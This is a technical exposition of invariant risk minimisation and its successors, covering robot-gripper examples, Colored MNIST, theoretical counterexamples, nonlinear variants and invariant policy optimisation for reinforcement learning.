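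The constraint is sometimes unnecessary. When people label photographs, they produce the label from the image, so the relation between image and label is often stable, and Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to do well there. By the same reasoning, ERM should suffice for demonstrations in which a person steers the arm using the view from the robot's own camera, provided that the policy's inputs were all recorded before the action and the data cover enough cases. IRM is more useful when the inputs include effects of the action, such as the motor reading.

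### Example 1 with a motor reading

The opening section's example of the cup and its shadow followed Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues. The gripper example fits the same equations if the expert's steadiness also differs between the laboratories. The weight $\eta_1$ and the expert's noise $\eta_Y$ then have the same variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one laboratory and 20 in the other, while the variance of the motor's noise $\eta_2$ is still 1 in both. Invariant causal prediction now rejects even the correct set $\{X_1\}$, because the variance of the prediction errors differs between the laboratories.

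At variance 10, least squares on both inputs gives the weight of the object a coefficient of 1/11 and the motor reading 10/11, with a mean squared error of 0.91. Now suppose that a new gripper reports its motor current with the opposite sign, so that $X_2 = -Y + \eta_2$. The rule with two inputs then misses the expert's force by

$$\tfrac{20}{11}\eta_1 + \tfrac{21}{11}\eta_Y - \tfrac{10}{11}\eta_2,$$

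and its mean squared error is $(400\cdot 10 + 441\cdot 10 + 100)/121 \approx 70$. Always applying the average force would give an error of only 20. The rule $Y = X_1$ still has an error of 10. These figures describe predictions on recorded data from the new gripper. In live control there would be a further problem, since the reading that the rule relies on would not exist until the robot had already gripped.

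In both training laboratories, the invariant rule performs more than ten times worse than the rule that also uses the motor. If every future gripper keeps the old sign, the robot gives up that performance for protection it never needs. Gu and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that tell cows from camels. A classifier that ignores the background is safest if the usual backgrounds might be reversed, but it is less accurate wherever most cows still stand on grass.

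### From the constraint to a penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, because checking a single candidate $\Phi$ means finding the best final layer in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty $\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$ that grows as $w$ moves away from being optimal in environment $e$. They add it to the loss with a weight $\lambda$:

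$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e).$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and the best final layer for that environment, but it does not work. In Example 1, let the features be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and let $w=(1,0)$, so that $c=0$ removes the motor reading completely. At variance 10 and any other value of $c$, the squared distance is

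$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2\left(1+\tfrac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

The distance is 1.65 at $c=1$, 83 at $c=0.1$ and more than 8,000 at $c=0.01$, but 0 at $c=0$. It jumps because regression makes up for a small nonzero $c$ with a large coefficient. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance approaches zero for large $c$. In this calculation it levels off at 0.83, but it still falls as $c$ grows, so gradient descent would increase $c$ and move away from the invariant solution.

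For least squares, the best final layer solves the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. Computing the distance requires inverting the matrix on the left, which causes the jump. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the inversion by penalising the squared difference between the two sides:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}} = \big\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\big\|^2.$$

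In the same example this equals $100c^2$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c=0$.

Training could still shrink the penalty $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ without making the predictor any more invariant. Dividing all the features by 100 and multiplying $w$ by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ 10,000 times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ and training only $\Phi$. For linear models, they prove that $w$ can be a single fixed number, because a linear rule $v$ is an invariant predictor for some representation if and only if $v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0$ in every environment. They therefore set $w=1.0$ and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself.

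For squared error, the remaining penalty is, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the loss with respect to this fixed $w$. That derivative also exists for other losses, which gives the practical algorithm, IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

The penalty is positive whenever one could lower the loss in some environment by making all predictions there slightly larger or slightly smaller. In Example 1, the derivative for a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

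$$2\left[\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b) + b^2\right].$$

ERM's weights are the same as in the cup task, $a=1/16$ and $b=15/16$. The derivative is then $+0.59$ in the laboratory with variance 10 and $-0.59$ in the other, so smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first laboratory and larger predictions would reduce it in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on these weights, but the penalty adds their squares, which are both positive. For the derivative to be zero at two different values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket that multiplies $\sigma^2$ and the term $b^2$ have to be zero, which is true only for the rules $Y=X_1$ and $Y=0$. The loss term favours $Y=X_1$, because always predicting zero doubles the error, so two laboratories are enough to identify that rule in this example.

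The weight $\lambda$ has to be large. Summed over both laboratories, the ERM rule has a loss of 1.9 and a penalty of 0.69, while the invariant rule $Y=X_1$ has a loss of 30 and no penalty. The ERM rule therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective for any $\lambda$ below about 41.

In practice, programs estimate the derivative from small random batches. Squaring a noisy estimate inflates the penalty, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the derivatives from two independent batches. Local minima are a more serious problem. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) plots IRMv1's objective for a problem with two parameters and finds that the objective often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one. An optimiser that starts near the ERM solution may therefore stay there.

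### The linear theorem

The constraint applies only to the training environments, but Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across those environments extends to every environment of the same kind if four premises hold.

1. In every environment, $Y^e = Z_1^e\cdot\gamma + \varepsilon^e$ with the same $\gamma$. The noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$, which stands for the stable causes, such as the object's weight. The robot need not observe these causes directly.
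2. The observation is a linear mixture of $Z_1^e$ and further variables $Z_2^e$, mixed in the same way everywhere, and some linear map recovers $Z_1^e$ from it. The variables in $Z_2^e$ may correlate with the causes and the noise in any way, as the motor reading does.
3. The representation $\Phi$ is a $d\times d$ matrix of rank $r>0$, where $d$ is the number of observed inputs, and it yields an invariant predictor in all training environments.
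4. The training environments are in general position. There are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them, and for every non-zero vector $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]x - \mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]$, one for each environment, span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

The predictor is then $Z_1\cdot\gamma$, and it is invariant in every environment that satisfies the first two premises. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learned linear rule differs from the correct one, and let $x$ be the difference. Invariance in the training environments implies that $\Phi$ maps each of the vectors in the fourth premise to zero. Since $\Phi$ has rank $r$, the vectors it maps to zero form a space of $d-r$ dimensions, but the vectors in the fourth premise span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

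With 10 inputs and a representation of rank 5, the formula gives $10-5+10/5=7$, so the theorem requires at least 8 environments. At rank 1 it requires 20. For a policy with 512 image features and a representation of rank 256, it requires 259 environments, each of which might be a separate kitchen. A higher rank lowers the requirement, but the designer cannot choose the rank freely, because $\Phi$ has to remove every direction in which the environments disagree.

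The environments must also differ in distribution, and the difference must not come from sorting the data by an effect of the action. Splitting one laboratory's recordings at random produces two environments with the same distribution. It can be worse to split them by motor reading. If one group contains all the high readings and the other all the low ones, objects of equal weight will have received a firmer grip in the first group, so the relation between weight and grip is no longer the same in both.

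Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that almost every choice of the matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]$ meets the dimension condition once there are enough environments. This result offers limited reassurance, because real environments tend to differ in a few specific respects. Their Example 1 fails the condition because its environments differ only in $\sigma^2$. For $x=(x_1,0)$, the vectors in the fourth premise are all multiples of $(x_1,\,x_1-1)$, so they lie on one line however many laboratories take part, and the condition requires two dimensions.

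In that example, IRM nevertheless finds the right rule from two environments, so the premises are sufficient but not necessary. Simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest this. They used 20 inputs and three training environments, where the formula would require 13 for a representation of rank 10. In some versions they also mixed the inputs or added a hidden common cause. IRM recovered the coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight versions, usually by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most of the true causes.

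The second premise is the hardest to meet for a robot with a camera, because an image is not a linear mixture of weights, positions and lighting. The theorem also assumes exact averages, which would require unlimited data. It describes solutions of the constrained problem, and IRMv1 may fail to find them.

### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues modified MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. They first flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that even a classifier that recognised every digit would match the label only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

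Colour is therefore the better predictor during training. However, its accuracy differs between the two training environments, while the accuracy of the digit's shape stays at 75%. IRM is meant to detect this difference. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
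| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

ERM mostly learned to use colour. A rule that uses only colour would score 85% in training and 10% on the test. ERM's 87.4% is higher than any rule based on shape and colour could reach on fresh images from the training environments, so it must also have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM came within about six percentage points of the model that never received the colours. It was not fully invariant, because the probability of the label still differed between environments for images with extreme model outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such images.

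The comparison relies on test results that a robot builder would not have. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the original experiment tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept those that did best on the test set, but used arbitrary settings for ERM. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings this search selected from 50 trials, including a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps. The experiment thus shows that IRMv1 can learn to ignore colour with suitable settings, but not that anyone could have found those settings from the training environments alone.

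### The missing nonlinear theorem

A neural network that classifies coloured digits is nonlinear, so the theorem does not cover it. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this. They had hoped to show that each additional environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible representations, as in the linear case, but could not find a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it usually holds. They left the problem to future work, and other researchers soon published counterexamples.

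*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) shows that a different training procedure can be equivalent to imposing IRM's constraint in the training environments, even for nonlinear models. The procedure gives each environment its own final layer and predicts with the average of these layers. Training adjusts the layers in turn, each to lower the loss in its own environment, until changing any one layer no longer lowers that loss. If sums and multiples of allowed layers are also allowed, changing one layer can turn the average into any other allowed layer. When training stops, the average must therefore be optimal in every training environment, which is IRM's constraint. In the paper's experiments, this procedure matched or exceeded IRMv1's accuracy and varied much less between runs. For unseen environments, Ahuja and colleagues rely on the same linear theorem.

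Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, has since written that the evidence that it outperforms ERM was limited. He gives two reasons in *Against All Likelihood* (2026): the optimisation problem is hard, and a single label per example carries too little information to determine which mechanism is invariant.

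## When the invariance guarantee fails

The linear theorem for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires many environments, observations that are linear mixtures of their causes, and exact averages. Few robot datasets meet any of these conditions. Researchers have studied what happens when each condition fails, and some have proposed versions of IRM that rest on other assumptions. IRMv1 also restricts the final layer to a single number, which can cause failures even in a problem with two binary inputs.

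### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, determined how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and it comes with two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The values $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, so $z_c$ contains the invariant features, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change with the environment. The learner receives only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ loses no information.

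Suppose that $f$ is linear, that there are $E$ training environments with unlimited data, and that $z_e$ has $d_e$ dimensions. If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, every non-zero linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint does not use $z_e$. If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses $z_e$ and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. Even exact optimisation of IRM's objective then selects a predictor that uses $z_e$ instead of the invariant one.

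In one example, the label records whether an expert grasps a cup by the handle or by the rim. The invariant feature is the visible angle of the handle, with mean $\pm 1$ and variance 1. Scene brightness and camera height also correlate with the grasp. Brightness has mean $\pm 2$ in laboratory A and $\pm 1$ in laboratory B, while height has mean $\pm 1$ in A and $\pm 2$ in B, and both have variance 1. Neither is invariant alone, since the best weight on brightness is 4 in A and 2 in B. But their sum has mean $\pm 3$ and variance 2 in both laboratories, so its best weight is 3 in both and it passes IRM's test.

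If the two grasps are equally common, a rule based on the handle alone is wrong 16% of the time. Adding the sum lowers the error to 1%, so IRM uses both. In a third laboratory where brightness and camera height have the opposite relation to the grasp, with means $\pm(-2,-1)$, this combined rule is wrong 93% of the time. A rule based on the sum alone would be wrong even more often there, although its training error is only 1.7%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor based only on environment-dependent features can satisfy the constraint and have lower error than the invariant predictor whenever those features carry a strong enough signal.

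The threshold comes from counting equations. A combination $p$ of the environment-dependent features, scaled to length 1, passes if $p\cdot\mu_e = \sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ in every environment, for some constant $\tilde\mu$. That gives $E$ equations in $d_e + 1$ unknowns, so a non-zero solution always exists while $E \le d_e$. A third training laboratory with means $\pm(3, 1)$ would rule out every combination of the two features, including the sum.

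This requirement is milder than the original theorem's. If 512 image features depend linearly on 10 invariant and 50 environment-dependent ones, and the representation has rank 10, the original formula requires 554 environments and the new one requires 51. But the new theorem also gives a lower limit, which the original lacked.

Fewer environments are needed if we assume that they vary smoothly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* considers environments that depend on a parameter, such as the brightness of a lamp. Suppose inputs and labels take finitely many values and every probability is an analytic function of the parameter (one whose values in a small region determine it everywhere). Then almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors of the whole family. Continuity is not enough, because a continuous family can start to vary in a new way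 outside the training range. With continuous inputs, as in the laboratory example, the proof needs training environments that fill a region of the parameter space. A dimmer switch might provide them, but changing from one gripper to another does not.

### Nonlinear observations

For nonlinear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. In the space of environment-dependent features, they draw a ball around each training environment's mean, large enough to contain nearly all the data from that environment. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them. The final layer is the one that ERM would choose.

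With 10 environments, 100 environment-dependent features of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, at most about 4 in a million training images fall outside the balls. Inside them, the predictor is identical to the best invariant one. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction outside, so it is close to zero. In a new environment whose mean lies 20 units from all the training means, fewer than one in ten million images fall inside a ball, and on all the others the predictor is identical to the ERM predictor. Such an environment need not be unusual, since two means drawn from a standard normal distribution would typically be 14 units apart. If the environment-dependent features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the theorem gives an error rate above about 97%.

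More data would hardly help expose this predictor, because with 200 environment-dependent features and balls of radius 20, fewer than one training image in 70 billion falls outside the balls. The theorem proves that the predictor exists but gives no reason to think gradient descent finds it. The exact constraint would reject the predictor, because the predictor's penalty is small but not zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* notes that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where the training data lie.

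The guarantee holds again if the training environments cover the space of possible environments. But Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM or worst-case training should then do just as well.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the assumption of linear mixing with others that make the hidden variables identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to reordering and a simple transformation of each one. The observation may be a smooth nonlinear function of the hidden variables plus noise, provided the function is injective and the same in every environment. Given the label and the environment, the hidden variables must follow a distribution from a broad exponential family. The data must also contain at least $k+1$ sufficiently different pairs of label and environment, where $k$ is the total number of statistics that describe this distribution.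 Each hidden variable needs at least two statistics, so 10 hidden variables require at least 21 pairs, which ten labels in three environments could supply.

Lu and colleagues' method first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses observations into hidden variables and reconstructs them, with the label and environment as extra inputs. It then searches the hidden variables for direct causes of the label, using the fact that two causes become more dependent on each other once the label is known and, under the method's assumptions, no other pair does. Finally, it trains a predictor on those causes alone. The authors prove that with infinite data this predictor is optimal in every environment that meets the assumptions. A new camera lens would violate those assumptions because it changes how the hidden variables produce the image.

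In a first test, they passed a cause and an effect of the target through a random neural network and made the effect far noisier at test time than in training. The mean squared error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for the new method. However, the target had a variance of 1, so always predicting its average would have given an error of about 1. With linear mixing, ERM and IRM had no measurable error, while the new method's test error was 1.0, the same as always predicting the average would give. The experiment supports the claim that the method ignores more of the spurious signal than IRM does in the nonlinear case, but the method was still far from the optimum in the theorem. The experiment also had only one cause, so it did not test the method's search for pairs of causes.

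### A single number as the final layer

Full IRM allows any function as the final layer, while IRMv1 allows only multiplication by a number. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows the difference with a problem in which two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the label $Y$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. $X_1$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while $X_2$ differs from $Y$ with a probability $\beta$ that varies between environments. Colored MNIST has this form, with the digit's shape as $X_1$ and its colour as $X_2$.

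The training environments have $(\alpha, \beta) = (0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$, so the stable input is also the more reliable one. In the test environment, $(0.1, 0.9)$, the relation between $X_2$ and the label is reversed. By symmetry, two numbers are enough to describe each rule: its output $a$ when both inputs are $+1$, and its output $b$ when $X_1=+1$ and $X_2=-1$. Reversing both inputs reverses the sign of the output. For squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero in an environment if

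$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,a + (\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

Both sides of the equation are linear in $\beta$, so if it holds in two environments, it holds in all of them. Matching the terms that contain $\beta$ gives $0.8(b^2-a^2) = b-a$, so either $a=b$ or $a+b=1.25$. The first case gives the zero rule and the invariant rule $a=b=0.8$. The second gives $a=0.956$, $b=0.294$ and the same pair in reverse order. Both rules in the second case depend on $X_2$, and adding more environments of this kind cannot eliminate them.

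The table gives each rule's loss, which is half the mean squared error.

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Training, $\beta=0.2$ | Training, $\beta=0.25$ | Test, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear final layer | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The published test loss for ERM is 0.28, but the published outputs of ERM's rule give 0.30. The linear form of IRM does worse than ERM on either figure. This form of IRM chooses the rule with 0.956 and 0.294 because that rule has the lowest training loss of the four that pass.

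The rule passes because two errors cancel. When the inputs disagree and $X_1=+1$, the rule outputs 0.29, but the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. When both inputs are $+1$, the rule outputs 0.956, slightly above the average labels of 0.946 and 0.929. A flexible final layer could correct the two outputs separately, so full IRM rejects the rule. Multiplying both outputs by a single number raises or lowers them together, and no such change reduces the loss.

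A larger penalty weight makes matters worse here because it moves the solution from ERM's rule towards the linear one and increases the dependence on $X_2$. The misleading solutions exist only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. The original Colored MNIST experiment used 0.25, so the problem could not have appeared there. Neural networks trained on coloured digits with the new probabilities had about the same test loss under IRMv1 and ERM. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

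Even with a flexible final layer, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss may not have the lowest worst-case risk. In another example from the same paper, two inputs each yield an invariant predictor. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ across environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, whose loss approaches 0.50 in the worst environment, slightly more than the first predictor's 0.47.

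### Finite data and the penalty weight

Probabilities estimated from real data are slightly off, and the exact constraint does not allow for these errors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* takes three environments with $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, where the linear form of IRM finds the right rule. When the paper changes the probabilities by at most 0.005, as sampling error might, linear IRM finds only the rule that always outputs zero. Each environment's equation describes an ellipse through the point $a=b=0$. With exact probabilities, the three ellipses also meet at the invariant rule, but after a small shift in each, they no longer meet there.

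IRMv1 tolerates such errors if its penalty weight $\lambda$ is moderate, but as $\lambda$ grows, its solution too drops abruptly to zero. In the gripper example of the previous section, $\lambda$ had to exceed about 41 before the invariant rule beat ERM's. The weight can therefore be too small or too large, and nobody had a principled way to choose it when the counterexample appeared in 2021. In theory, $\lambda$ should grow with the amount of data. Another proposal is to accept a final layer whose loss is within some tolerance of the best in each environment, but it was unclear how to implement this for flexible final layers.

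Large networks can also make the penalty useless. A network that reproduces every training label exactly has no error left to reduce, so with squared error the IRMv1 penalty is zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses. *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) cites a related proof by Wald and colleagues (2022) that fitting the training data perfectly can rule out invariance. A robot policy with billions of parameters may well be able to memorise a few hundred training demonstrations.

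*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that a second network computes from the representation's parameters. It builds on earlier work that interprets IRMv1's penalty as a total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. One version of the method averages the size of the gradient instead of its square. The main network is trained to minimise the loss plus the weighted penalty, while the second network is trained to maximise the weighted penalty.

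They prove that any solution is an equilibrium between the two networks, and that training converges if step $k$ has length $1/k^p$ with $p>1$. These steps have a finite total length, so the parameters converge whether or not they have reached a good solution. For $p=2$, they can never move further than about 1.64 from where they started. Neither theorem bounds the risk in an unseen environment. Because the penalty cannot be negative, lowering the weight never improves the second network's objective, so the network is not trained to lower it, which can be harmful when data are scarce.

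The measured gains are modest but fairly consistent. On a smile-recognition task in which smiling correlated with gender, accuracy in the worst test environment was 74.1% for IRM and 75.6% for the new method with absolute gradients. On satellite land-cover data, it was 64.3% and 66.4%. The main comparisons do not include ERM, so they do not show whether either method improves on it.

### Classification without overlap

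The linear theorem allows test inputs to lie far outside the training range, because the coefficients of a linear regression determine its predictions everywhere. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that classification is harder, because many boundaries can separate the same training data perfectly, and those data don't determine which boundary is right elsewhere.

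In their example, the label equals the invariant input $x_1$. The spurious input $x_2$ matches $x_1$ more than half the time, at a rate that varies by environment. Both inputs are 0 or 1 in training. The rule "output 1 if $x_1 + 0.9x_2 \ge 0.95$" is correct for all four combinations of inputs, so it has zero classification error in every training environment and satisfies IRM's constraint for that error, even with infinitely many training environments. But if $x_2$ is $-1$ in a new environment, the rule wrongly outputs 0 when $x_1=1$.

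Here the invariant input contains all the information in the observation about the label. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this is true of most datasets that people label, and they report that IRM did no better than ERM on a version of Colored MNIST where it holds. It would also be true of demonstrations in which a person chooses between two grasps using only the robot's own camera. As suggested in the previous section, ERM should suffice for such demonstrations if they cover enough cases. If they don't, IRM offers no extra protection.

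The remedy requires training and test inputs to occupy the same region, rather than letting the inputs shift freely. It also adds an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours representations with less information. In the example, $x_1$ alone contains 1 bit. If $x_2$ agrees with it 80% of the time, the score $x_1 + 0.9x_2$ contains 1.72 bits, so the bottleneck favours the rule that uses only $x_1$. Ahuja and colleagues prove that invariance and a bottleneck together work whether or not the invariant features contain all the information about the label. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success without enough overlap between training and test inputs. This result applies to a robot that meets a colour or camera height outside its training range.

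### Counting a robot dataset's environments

Most of these repairs still need labelled data from several environments. Norman and Meir's method needs no labels, but it still needs a record of which environment each observation came from. It replaces IRM's condition on the average label with the condition that the features have the same distribution in every environment. This could make video without recorded actions useful for robots. Like other methods that match feature distributions, it may discard a cause such as an object's weight.

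Their autoencoder splits each image into an invariant part and an environment-dependent part. They trained it on handwritten digits with a white square in the top-left or bottom-right corner. It could then move digits with squares in the other two corners into a training environment reasonably well. When they trained it on red and green digits instead, the same procedure failed for blue ones. The blue channel had been zero in every training image, so the data contained no information about how it varies, and adding more red and green digits would not have provided any.

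The same applies to robot data, where many episodes can come from few environments. Xing and colleagues' study of shortcuts covered 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment. If each sub-dataset counts as one environment, the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues allows at most 26 environment-dependent dimensions, and even that would require images to be linear mixtures. The position and angle of one camera take up six of these dimensions, which leaves 20 for lighting, backgrounds, table heights and grippers.

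Splitting each sub-dataset by scene gives more environments, but it helps only with features that differ between the scenes. A hundred object layouts filmed by one fixed camera still count as one environment for learning invariance to the camera.

Almost every task occurs in only one of those sub-datasets, so at this level there is usually only one environment per task, and a method cannot identify invariant relationships from a single environment. It could pool related tasks, for example by treating all grasps of cups as one task, but it would then have to assume that the same features determine the right action in all of them.

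## Invariant policies in reinforcement and imitation learning

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for predicting labels, where a wrong prediction does not affect the next example. But a robot's actions change what its camera records next, so a rule that predicts the expert's actions equally well in every recorded kitchen can still fail when it controls the arm.

Several actions may also be equally good. Demonstrators in one laboratory may prefer to grasp mugs by the handle and those in another by the rim, although both grasps work in both laboratories. The average action for a given mug then differs between the laboratories, which violates IRM's constraint even though nothing relevant to the task has changed. When a reward is available, one can instead require a single policy to earn the highest possible reward in every environment, which allows the policy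 to use any of the good actions.

### Invariant policy optimisation

Sonar and colleagues built an algorithm, Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO), on this requirement. Let $J^e(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, and let $\Phi$ turn observations into features, as in IRM. The objective is

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} J^e(\pi\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J^e(\pi\circ\Phi)=\max_{\bar\pi}J^e(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ in each training environment } e.$$

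This is IRM's objective with reward in place of loss. $J^e$ averages over the trajectories that the policy produces, so it includes the effect of each action on later observations. The training environments must differ only in ways that leave the optimal actions unchanged, such as the colour of a key the robot must fetch.

To solve the problem, Sonar and colleagues adapted the game that Ahuja and colleagues proposed for classifiers, giving each environment its own policy $\pi^e$ instead of its own final layer. The robot always acts on the average of these policies. When the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions, the algorithm averages the policies' scores for each action. When actions are continuous, each policy outputs a normal distribution, and the algorithm averages the means and the standard deviations.

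Training rewards the average of the policies' proposals, so the separate policies need not make sense by themselves. Averaging can therefore work even when several actions are good. Suppose that a gripper can hold a mug at position $-1$ or $+1$, and that the policies for two kitchens each propose one of these. The average is 0, which misses the mug. Updates to the first policy can move its proposal to $-3$, which brings the average to $-1$, and the grasp then works in both kitchens.

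Training cycles through the environments. In each one, the robot runs the average policy, but training updates only that environment's policy to raise the reward there. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. If no change to any single policy can raise the reward in its environment, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and their average satisfies the constraint.

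These turns, known as best-response updates, may never reach an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues knew of no method guaranteed to find one in games of this type. In their experiment with coloured images of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75%, because one environment's updates increased the reliance on colour and the other's reduced it. They stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve.

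### Why the representation is often the identity

The algorithm can also update $\Phi$ occasionally. In most of their tests, Sonar and colleagues instead set $\Phi$ to the identity, so the policy receives the whole observation. They argue that a policy network can extract the causal features itself. A good policy that first removes the key's colour and then chooses an action is still a function of the full observation.

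This shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that the constraint selects it. When the representation is the identity, the constraint compares the policy with every policy that uses the whole observation. If an extra feature helps in even one training environment, a policy that ignores it is not the best one there and violates the constraint. The shadow in the cup task is such a feature. Ahuja and colleagues proved that using the identity loses nothing, but only compared with invertible representations, which cannot discard the shadow either.

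If the extra features never help, as with the key's colour, IPO's constraint adds nothing to ordinary training. If some policy is optimal in every training environment, the highest possible pooled reward is the sum of the highest rewards in the separate environments, so any policy that achieves it is optimal in each of them. With the identity representation, the policies that satisfy the constraint are therefore exactly those that maximise the pooled reward. IPO and ordinary training can differ only in which of these policies they reach, or how close they get.

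### Three tests in simulation

The first test was a linear control problem in which a policy has to bring a 20-dimensional state $s$ to zero without using large actions. The observation contains 20 numbers that determine the state, plus up to 2,000 distractors. Both are linear functions of the state, but the function for the distractors differs between environments. The table gives the cost in a new environment (lower is better) as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

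| Method | 2 environments, 1,000 distractors | 5 environments, 1,000 distractors | 10 environments, 1,000 distractors | 5 environments, 100 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled cost | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 46.3 ± 2.4 |
| The same, with a two-layer policy | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 | 36.3 ± 0.5 |
| IPO, identity representation | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 42.5 ± 2.0 |
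| IPO, learned representation | 71.3 ± 2.1 | 53.9 ± 1.1 | 45.3 ± 0.45 | 38.5 ± 0.6 |
| Oracle that receives the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

With 1,000 distractors, IPO's advantage is much larger than the spread between runs, but the invariance constraint cannot explain it. The policy is a matrix $K$ with 1,020 weights per action dimension. These weights must satisfy 20 linear equations to be optimal in one environment. Five environments give 100 equations, which leaves 920 degrees of freedom, so a policy can depend heavily on the distractors and still be optimal in all five. Ruling out every such policy would take 51 environments.

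The gain must therefore come from the training procedure. IPO trains one matrix per environment and averages them, and in all three tests it used half the learning rate of its competitors. Such choices can matter a lot. The two-layer policy can represent only the same linear rules as the one-layer policy, yet it reduced the cost from 78.6 to 64.5 with five environments. With 100 distractors, it did better than both versions of IPO.

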